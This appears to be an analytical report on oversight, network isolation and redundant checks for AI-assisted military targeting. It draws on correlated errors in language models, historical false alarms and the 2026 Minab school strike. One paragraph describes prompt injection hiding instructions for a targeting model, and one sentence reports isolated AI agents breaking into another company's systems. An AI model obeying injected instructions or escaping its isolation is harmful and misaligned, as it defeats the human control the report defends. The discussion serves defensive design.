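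Lauren Kahn, who led the West Point study, argues that putting a person in front of a machine doesn't make it safe, but she doesn't want to remove the person. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who remain responsible for the aircraft but keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn recommends training, testing and better organisation, which armed forces can impose on their users more easily than companies can. The launch example is less helpful for targeting. Engineers know what a good launch looks like and can measure it thousands of times, but often nobody knows whether a target nomination was right until after the strike, and it may not be clear even then.

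In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the Army War College, accepts that reliability is a good standard for software that identifies vehicles, because people can check its answers. He considers it a poor standard for plans and predictions of enemy intent, since a plan may fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning. He proposes instead judging how well the whole system of people, software and procedures fits its surroundings, which he calls "cognitive fit".

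Fit has three parts. Representation is whether the system picks up relevant information and presents it clearly, which at the depot would include the age of the no-strike list. Inference is whether people and software together produce plausible explanations, such as the six trucks belonging to an aid agency. Adaptation is whether feedback changes what the system does next, for example whether somebody corrects the database after an analyst rejects a recommendation. A commander would assess all three repeatedly during an operation to check for drift.

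Pfaff's proposal usefully draws attention to the missing telephone call instead of the image model's score, but it offers no number or pass mark. A commander can reject software that fails 3 tests in 100, but two officers could disagree about whether the same staff "fits". Measured failure and catch rates are still more useful than fit for identifying vehicles, though fit may be the best available standard for judging a plan that depends on the enemy's reaction, where no trustworthy failure rate exists.

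Pfaff also repeats an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This is sometimes true, since halving the failure rate gains nothing if reviewers then miss twice the share of errors. But if the number of wrong recommendations falls from 20 to 2, at most 2 can get through even if reviewers catch neither, so the danger comes mainly from modest improvements that people mistake for large ones.

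Lawmakers have so far avoided saying how much review is enough, which is the hardest part of the question. The scholar Paul Lushenko said in Small Wars Journal (2026) that even defining "human oversight" is a challenge. A memorandum from President Trump calls for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would carry it out or how. The House bill, as Axios describes it, would accept "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and a reviewer who clicks to approve a recommendation after 20 seconds might satisfy that wording.

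Requiring reviewers to verify recommendations without AI could catch more errors, but it would take time. If checking a target against an independent source takes half an hour, 20 reviewers working 12-hour shifts can check 480 targets in a day. A commander who wants to strike 1,000 that day would need 42 reviewers, or would have to leave 520 targets for later.

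## What does isolating the system protect against, and what does it cost?

The liaison officer can catch the mistake at the depot because the officer's knowledge did not come from the software. Keeping the evidence used to check the system separate from the system's own evidence is one kind of isolation. Engineers can also put the software on a separate network or allow it only to advise.

| Isolation of | In the corps | What it stops | What it lets through |
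|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | The software runs on a classified network, and data enters and leaves only at guarded transfer points | Intruders, and faults that spread between computers | Bad data that staff bring in, and bad advice that they carry out |
| Permissions | The software can recommend a target but cannot edit the no-strike list or send a fire order | Actions that nobody approved | Wrong advice that somebody approves |
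| Evidence | The analyst confirms the target with a source the software does not use | Errors in the software's own data or model | Errors that both sources share |

Even if the corps ran its software on its most closely guarded network, it could still hit the grain store, because an officer would read the nomination on one screen and type the coordinates into another. Advice has no effect until it leaves the system, so someone will always transfer it deliberately, and isolation makes a wrong recommendation no harder to transfer than a right one.

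### Networks and permissions

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) offers some concrete design rules for using AI with computers that control physical equipment, such as dams and water plants. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote this civilian guidance with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies represent seven countries. The rules are voluntary and do not mention artillery, but they apply fairly well to it.

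The central rule is that the protected network should push data out to the AI, and the AI should have no standing connection back into the network. In the corps, the artillery network would send the software its battery positions and ammunition counts, and an officer would enter each fire order by hand. CISA also advises operators to check AI output against other sensors, log the AI's actions under its own identity, and set a performance threshold below which they return to methods that don't use AI.

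Entering orders by hand takes time, and an officer who types thousands of coordinates will mistype some. One wrong digit can move a strike by kilometres. The Army's version of Maven avoids these errors by sending the coordinates automatically after approval. A compromise would be a transfer point that accepts only coordinates in a fixed format and holds them until an officer on the artillery side releases them.

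A closed network gives little protection against hostile material in the data it receives. In prompt injection, an enemy hides instructions in a document or message, and the language model that reads it follows them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) therefore argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that separate software has to enforce the limits on what a model may do. They propose automating low-risk actions, requiring a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. The corps's software might then request another drone pass on its own, but need an analyst's confirmation to list a target and verification from an outside source before a strike. The paper reports no experiments. Such limits would stop an injected instruction from firing a gun, but not from reordering the target list, which would still look normal to the analyst.

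Isolation can also fail outright, as it did in a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems.

### How much does a second check add?

If two independent checks each miss 20 per cent of wrong nominations, the second misses 20 per cent of those the first missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent.

Checks that share a database or a model do worse. Reliability engineers describe the overlap with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a check's misses that come from a cause common to both checks. If each check misses a share q of the errors, then approximately

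share missed by both = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers misses from shared causes, which the second check cannot catch. The second term covers the remaining misses, which coincide only by chance. With q at 0.2 and β at 0.3, the terms are 0.06 and about 0.02, so the two checks together miss about 8 per cent, twice what they would miss if they were independent.

| Number of checks | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed if β = 0.3 |
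|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.0% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They show that adding auditors with the same shared parts cannot reduce the miss rate below the shared term, here 6 per cent. A single second check that shared nothing with the first would reduce it to 4 per cent.

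It can therefore be better to make checks more different from each other than to make each one more accurate. Cutting β from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the joint miss rate to about 5 per cent. To get the same result with β at 0.3, the corps would have to improve both checks until each missed only 14 per cent. At the depot, β was close to 1 for any reviewer who consulted the old site database, so that review added almost nothing.

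The model rests on the assumption that checks that share no components never miss the same error, which Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge is too generous. An analyst and an image model share no components, but both may mistake an aid truck for a launcher in blurred video. A telephone call or a radar image is therefore a better second check than another look at the same video. Nuclear warning centres seek confirmation from a different kind of sensor for the same reason.

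### Programs that fail together

The best-known test of independence dates from 1986. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write an anti-missile program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

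Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if their failures had been independent. Some of the shared mistakes were errors in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher does not explain the result.

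Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI models from several companies in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. Most of the faults were in two of the fifteen launch conditions, where many programs calculated the wrong kind of circle around three points. Changing the coding tool or the language did not remove the overlap.

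Redundancy still helped. When the researchers grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and caused more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting corrects for a fault that only one program has, but if two of the three have the same fault, the majority answer is wrong.

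### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Buying a second model from another company gives an armed force some independence, but recent measurements suggest it is much less than the different brand names imply.

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that this happened 60 per cent of the time across 71 models on one set of questions, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87 per cent. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the vote could not identify which one.

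*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated that a panel of nine models from seven families was worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they agreed. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were marked against the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

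Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model got the same 17 wrong. The answer key may be wrong on a few of those. On the rest, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have found a correct one.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) is the study that most closely matches a second check on a target. Pairs of models judged whether the same claims were true, and both accepted the same false claim in 13.3 per cent of cases. The correlation between their errors was 0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always err together. If two checks each miss 20 per cent, that correlation gives a joint miss rate of 8 per cent, as does a β of 0.3.

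Pairing models from different families hardly helped. With classifiers trained to read the models' internal signals, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly. The explanation is that two checks can also miss the same error because each misses many, and a partner from another family may be less accurate. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a corps should measure the pair it intends to use rather than rely on the models being from different families.

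Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that works when nobody knows the correct answer. Testers give both models a claim and its opposite. If both models label both statements true, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models label the false statement true and the true one false, so finding no shared errors is only weak evidence that there are none.

Shared errors may be a bigger problem in predictions about an enemy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three companies' models on 568 questions about world events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. That figure overstates the problem, because two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have identical errors, and so a perfect correlation by this measure. The models were also from the GPT-4o generation, several generations behind today's.

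Newer models make fewer mistakes, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when wrong. With such models, fewer wrong nominations would reach the second check, but it would catch a smaller share of them. None of these studies used military data, so they are reason to doubt that β is near zero, but they don't give a value for the corps.

### What isolation costs

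The first drawback of isolation is that updates arrive late. If staff copy the no-strike list to the isolated network once a week, a new entry waits three and a half days on average, and the corps's software produces about 500 nominations in that time. Isolation may have contributed to the failure at the depot, where the software was using a two-week-old copy of the list. More frequent copying reduces the delay but gives intruders and corrupted files more chances to get in.

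A closed network also delays patches, including repairs for known faults. But it protects the corps from an unexpected update in the middle of a battle, so its test results still apply to the software it is running. CISA recommends both regular updates and testing away from live equipment, which means paying for a second set of equipment. It also warns of extra hardware, slower data transmission and difficulty combining data from segregated networks.

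A duplicate model must also be checked separately, which doubles the 500 hours of checking needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Updating either model means repeating part of that work.

The most dangerous drawback of isolation is that a correction may never reach the source database. If data can flow only outwards, an analyst who discovers that the depot holds grain cannot correct the database from the same screen. The analyst or a colleague has to send the correction by another route, and someone else has to enter it. A note can be recorded in one system while the target record in another stays wrong, as seems to have happened with a note about a school in Minab, Iran.

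The corps can reduce this danger by letting additions to the no-strike list enter the isolated system quickly and automatically, while requiring two people to approve removals. Removals need the stricter check because a mistaken one may kill people, which is worse than leaving a valid target off limits. Additions would still need a digital signature, or an enemy could protect its own launchers by adding them to the list.

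A signature proves who sent a file but doesn't prove that the file is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a survey of web addresses in which 74 readings stopped exactly at the measuring software's size limit. A signature on one of those readings would be valid even though the reading covered only part of the page. Each copy of the no-strike list should include the number of entries it should contain, so that a simple program can reject a truncated copy.

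### Depending on one supplier

A commercial supplier can cause a failure even when the software works correctly. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe how a supplier might do so by changing a model's version, restricting its uses or withdrawing access. A corps can therefore stop receiving target lists because of a contract as well as because of jamming.

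The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals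 court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

Being able to replace a supplier matters whichever side is right about the restrictions. A government that rejects a supplier's terms needs an alternative, and a supplier that objects to a use can refuse it with less danger to troops if the troops have another system. One contractor expected certification of a replacement for Claude to take 12 to 18 months. Even if that had begun on the first day of Claude's six-month phase-out, there could have been a gap of 6 to 12 months.

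Wei and Shu propose to shorten such gaps by treating every model as a replaceable part. Government-owned software would convert each model's output to a common format and hold the permissions, logs and rules for escalating cases. The armed force would control when versions change and keep the right to return to an old one. Wei and Shu would judge a purchase by whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

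The proposal is conceptual, so it includes no evidence of how much time it would save. A common format may also discard useful information, such as one model's better confidence signal. A corps could test both by swapping models during an exercise, timing the change, and comparing errors before and after. The second supplier would probably help more with an outage than with a wrong answer, because both models would still read the same entry for the depot.

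## What happened when earlier warning and air-defence systems erred under pressure?

Armed forces have published little about how staffs handle wrong advice from AI in battle, but older computer systems have a longer record. In four cases between 1979 and 2003, officers had only minutes to decide how to act on wrong or misread output. The systems involved combined data from several sensors and presented the result to people under pressure, much as a decision-support system does, although none used machine learning.

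### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

At 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed hundreds of Soviet missiles on their way (UPI, 2019). Someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live warning computers.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter of a false missile warning. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. But some satellites and radars also sent their data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, and that data showed no attack. Officers there noticed the discrepancy within a minute, and senior officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

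By then, fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) states that bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown had better access to the records, though he also had a reason to reassure the president. He told Carter that the system corrected errors before they could spread dangerously.

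Seven months later, a different fault caused another alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles at 2.26 a.m. Eastern time and more 18 seconds later. The command's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

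When Strategic Air Command telephoned, NORAD's staff replied that they had no sign of a launch. They couldn't see what their own computers were sending out. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data was false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of an attack, and the numbers varied between command posts.

These officers had plenty of experience in recognising implausible attacks. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147, nearly two a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America. They were used to deciding that an alarming signal was harmless. Planting known errors in a reviewer's queue is meant to provide the same kind of practice.

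On 6 June, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault reappeared, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the line-check message and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to check NORAD's data against the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. Congress's auditors at GAO later told Congress that the faulty chip cost 46 cents. Their 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, put the cost of a separate test centre, built after the 1979 alarm, at $16 million.

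Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before launching an attack. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right if the reaction meant is a bomber taking off. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the staff would have recognised a real attack if stray data had preceded it. The false alarms don't show whether they would have, because no real missiles were coming.

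### One officer's judgement in 1983

On 1 September 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the Soviet Union feared retaliation. Just after midnight on 26 September, its satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American missile launch, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*. Oko then reported four more missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. After about five minutes, by the usual account, he told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

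Petrov had no second sensor to consult at first, because ground radars could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon. He later said he had doubted that the United States would start a war with just five missiles, and had distrusted a system that had only recently entered service. He also admitted that he had not been sure. His ideas about American strategy provided some independent evidence, since they did not come from the satellites, but this was much weaker evidence than an empty radar screen would have been.

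The case is also less well documented than the others. The Soviet government published no inquiry, and the story depends heavily on interviews that Petrov gave years later. He believed that some of his colleagues would have passed the warning on. If he was right, the warning stopped with him because of his temperament and because he happened to be on duty. He also said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm, which would be unlikely to encourage other officers to question a warning.

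### Sound data and a wrong report on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and warplanes. The ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and collected accurate data. The data showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was diving towards the ship and gaining speed.

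The error began when an operator sent a radio query for the aircraft's identification code and received one that Iranian F-14 fighters used. He had aimed the query at the airfield, and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never appeared again, but the crew kept calling the aircraft an F-14. In the inquiry's account, which differs slightly from that of Kahn and colleagues, Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, so it gave the crew no identification to reject. It supplied the altitude and speed, and the crew had to identify the aircraft themselves.

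A petty officer then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although the readout at his station would have shown it climbing. Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way misperceives information that doesn't fit. The captain's adviser on air threats passed on the report without checking the readout in front of him. The captain, occupied with the boats and a fouled gun, relied on the adviser.

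Three other crew members also thought the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached this conclusion independently. If they had only heard it from the petty officer, their agreement gave the captain no additional evidence.

The ship had detected the aircraft seven minutes and five seconds before the captain decided to fire. He had known of a possible threat for about four minutes and had less than a minute for the final decision. Somebody could still have read the altitude in a few seconds. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended examining a way to show on the ship's large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. By the definition used here, the identification equipment failed because it misled an operator who relied on it, but the altitude readout did not fail.

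The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. If Crowe was right, a better altitude display would probably not have saved the airliner. There is some evidence against his view. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. However, the Sides, unlike the Vincennes, was not fighting off boats at the time.

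Crowe also repeated the crew's mistakes to the public. His first statements described the aircraft as diving outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The inquiry later found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

### Patriot and the two lost aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space.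 Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile, and Patriot shot down two aircraft. That is about one loss per 20,000 missions. Hawley instead counts the two losses against Patriot's 11 engagements, a rate of nearly one in five. When real targets are so rare, a system can be right about almost every aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires.

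The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March, and its descent resembled the flight path of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, describes Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles as very broad, because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

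Several barriers should still have protected the aircraft:

- Its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should have answered Patriot's coded radio query, but it had a fault, probably in the power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning.
- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.
- Battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the air traffic, but the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had to relay messages through another battery.
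- The crew could have held fire, but they had about one minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

Patriot's software treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of an enemy missile. In this common-cause failure, the broken IFF equipment both helped produce the wrong label and removed the check most likely to correct it. The British board thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because Patriot would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed the Patriot crew.

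Some of these weaknesses were already known. IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley had described the dangers of automation in air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper. He says the Army reduced crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War because it was so pleased with Patriot's performance.

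After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted to check each target again before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or did not remember that a ready launcher would fire automatically. A launcher fired at the false track, and the interceptor's seeker locked onto the F-18.

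The standby order was a containment measure, and it might have worked if the batteries had also switched to semi-automatic mode. Because they had not, they fired when they had only been ordered to prepare. An exercise might well have revealed the problem, but the commanders introduced the procedure in the middle of a war.

After the second loss, the Air Force allowed Patriot batteries to fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to obtain permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. The rule did no harm, because Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), a study for the US Navy, warns against both trusting AI too much and refusing to use it, and Patriot's commanders moved most of the way from the first error to the second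 within weeks.

### Minutes and independent evidence

| Case | Did prevention fail? | Did containment hold? | Time to decide | Did the checks use independent evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Yes, test data entered the live system | Mostly, though some aircraft took off | Under 6 minutes | Yes, direct data from satellites and radars |
| NORAD, 1980 | Yes, a chip failed | Mostly, though bombers started their engines | A few minutes | Yes, direct data from satellites and radars |
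| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Yes, satellites reported false launches | Yes | About 5 minutes, by the usual account | Only Petrov's ideas about American strategy at first |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Partly, the identification was wrong but the altitude was right | No | 7 minutes from detection, under 1 for the final decision | No, though an accurate readout was available |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Yes, the software mislabelled the aircraft | No | About 1 minute | No |
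| Patriot and the F-18, 2003 | Yes, interference created a false track | No | Unclear | No, the second look never happened |

The time available does not fully explain the results. The Vincennes crew had about seven minutes and never checked the altitude properly, while officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed the 1979 discrepancy within one minute because engineers had given them a separate line to the sensors years earlier. A corps that waits until a battle to look for an independent source will find such checks harder.

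Another advantage in the nuclear cases was that more steps separated the warning from anything irreversible. A bomber crew can start its engines, wait and switch them off again, whereas the Patriot crew's next step was to launch. The NORAD cases had both independent evidence and extra steps, so we cannot tell from them which mattered more.

Four chosen cases cannot show how often systems fail or how often people catch the errors. These cases are famous because they ended in deaths or nearly started a war. Quietly averted accidents are under-reported, which can make containment look worse than it is. NORAD kept no records of false data from its own equipment before June 1980, and its spokesmen could say only that such errors might happen two or three times a year. Hawley heard several stories of Patriot nearly hitting friendly aircraft in 1991, but they remained anecdotes. Secrecy hides other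 cases for decades. Many of the records of the 1979 and 1980 alarms first appeared in 2012, in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

The record of nuclear false alarms is also biased in the opposite direction. If a false alarm had started a nuclear war, there might be no historians left to study it, so the perfect record of containment is partly due to survivorship bias.

### Can an organisation make such systems safe?

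The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody planned and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Safeguards add more parts, which can interact in new ways. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, metal plates added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

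The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a long series of near-accidents. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a radar station reported a launch from Cuba while its operators were running a test tape. NORAD made much the same mistake in 1979.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more optimistic. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had far fewer accidents than their dangers might suggest. They called such bodies high-reliability organisations and attributed their safety to constant training, overlapping checks, leaders who put safety first, and a culture in which junior staff could stop an operation.

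Perrow and Sagan's theory explains the 1980 alarm and the loss of the F-18 well. NORAD's line-check message and the standby order were both safeguards, but the message became the source of the false warning and the order helped cause the second shootdown. On 3 June 1980, even the conference that officers called to end the incident prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and the aircraft left the ground after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

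Safeguards can also become less effective as operators get used to them. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, cites the Therac-25 radiation machine in a March 2026 opinion piece for Military Times. It stopped so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that its operators got used to pressing a key to continue, and some patients received fatal overdoses. He argues that having a person who only approves a machine's actions is worse than having no oversight. That goes too far as a general rule, but it fits the Therac-25 better than NORAD, where officers had other data and a duty to assess it.

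The theory is less helpful in explaining why the NORAD errors went no further. The warning system was complex and had little time to spare, yet an additional safeguard, the direct lines from the sensors, contained the errors. The theory also doesn't indicate how often accidents will happen, so a long period without one is weak evidence against it. And calling an accident inevitable can excuse faults that people could have fixed. GAO described the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 as preventable, and the armed forces knew about the IFF problem before they invaded Iraq.

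The high-reliability school has a good explanation for much of what went wrong with Patriot. Hawley describes crews who learned rote drills, moved to other jobs before becoming experts, and rarely practised questioning the system. Aboard the Vincennes, an inexperienced officer had taken over the post meant to provide a second check on aircraft reports.

But the captain's main adviser passed on the false altitude even though he was fully qualified and had served on the ship for five years. Training people to rely on each other makes a team faster, but it can also spread one person's mistake. NORAD also fits the school's argument poorly. Hart and Goldwater found that management of the warning system was split among several commands, and congressional auditors found its new computers late and inadequate. NORAD was not a model organisation but still contained its errors, though its crews were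 experienced.

The evidence from carriers may not apply to war either. In peacetime, a carrier's crew can delay flights, repeats the same operations every day and soon learns whether they worked. A Patriot crew may wait through weeks of false tracks for one real missile. A general who asked Hawley for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

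Hawley calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but also blames the Army for failing to behave like a high-reliability organisation. Both claims can be true if better training makes accidents rarer without eliminating them. He reports that the Army improved its training after 2003, but that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

The dispute matters for any barrier that a corps adds in a hurry. For example, a corps might respond to a wrong strike by holding every fire order at the artillery network until an officer releases it. Before anyone relies on the hold, the staff should rehearse what happens when 30 approved orders are waiting and a commander tells the guns to get ready. If releasing the hold sends all 30 at once, the corps has repeated the mistake that destroyed the F-18.

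## What do AI targeting systems in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran show?

The officers in those older cases had minutes to judge an object in the sky. In recent wars, software has also recommended buildings and people as targets, and a bad recommendation may come from a mistake made years earlier. The best-documented example is the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran.

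American forces used Maven heavily in that war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two allies struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. By those figures, they struck more than twice as many targets on the first day as on an average day that month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for the website Foreign Policy In Focus, puts American strikes at 13,500 and says that Maven supported almost all of them.

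### The school in Minab

The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the school building had once been part of the base. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 that morning, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, and the teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At least two missiles hit the school while many children were still waiting. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, quotes a surviving teacher who said the first missile hit at about 11.16.

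Airwars lists at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Its upper estimate is 168, which was also the Iranian authorities' figure until April, when the Minab prosecutor reduced it to 156, including 120 pupils. *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026), an essay written three weeks after the strike, gives 175 to 180. The two lowest figures, 156 and 157, are probably the most reliable because they come from identifying the victims one by one.

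The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike in Iran. An initial military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, as Reuters first reported on 5 March (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump blamed Iran, and later said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

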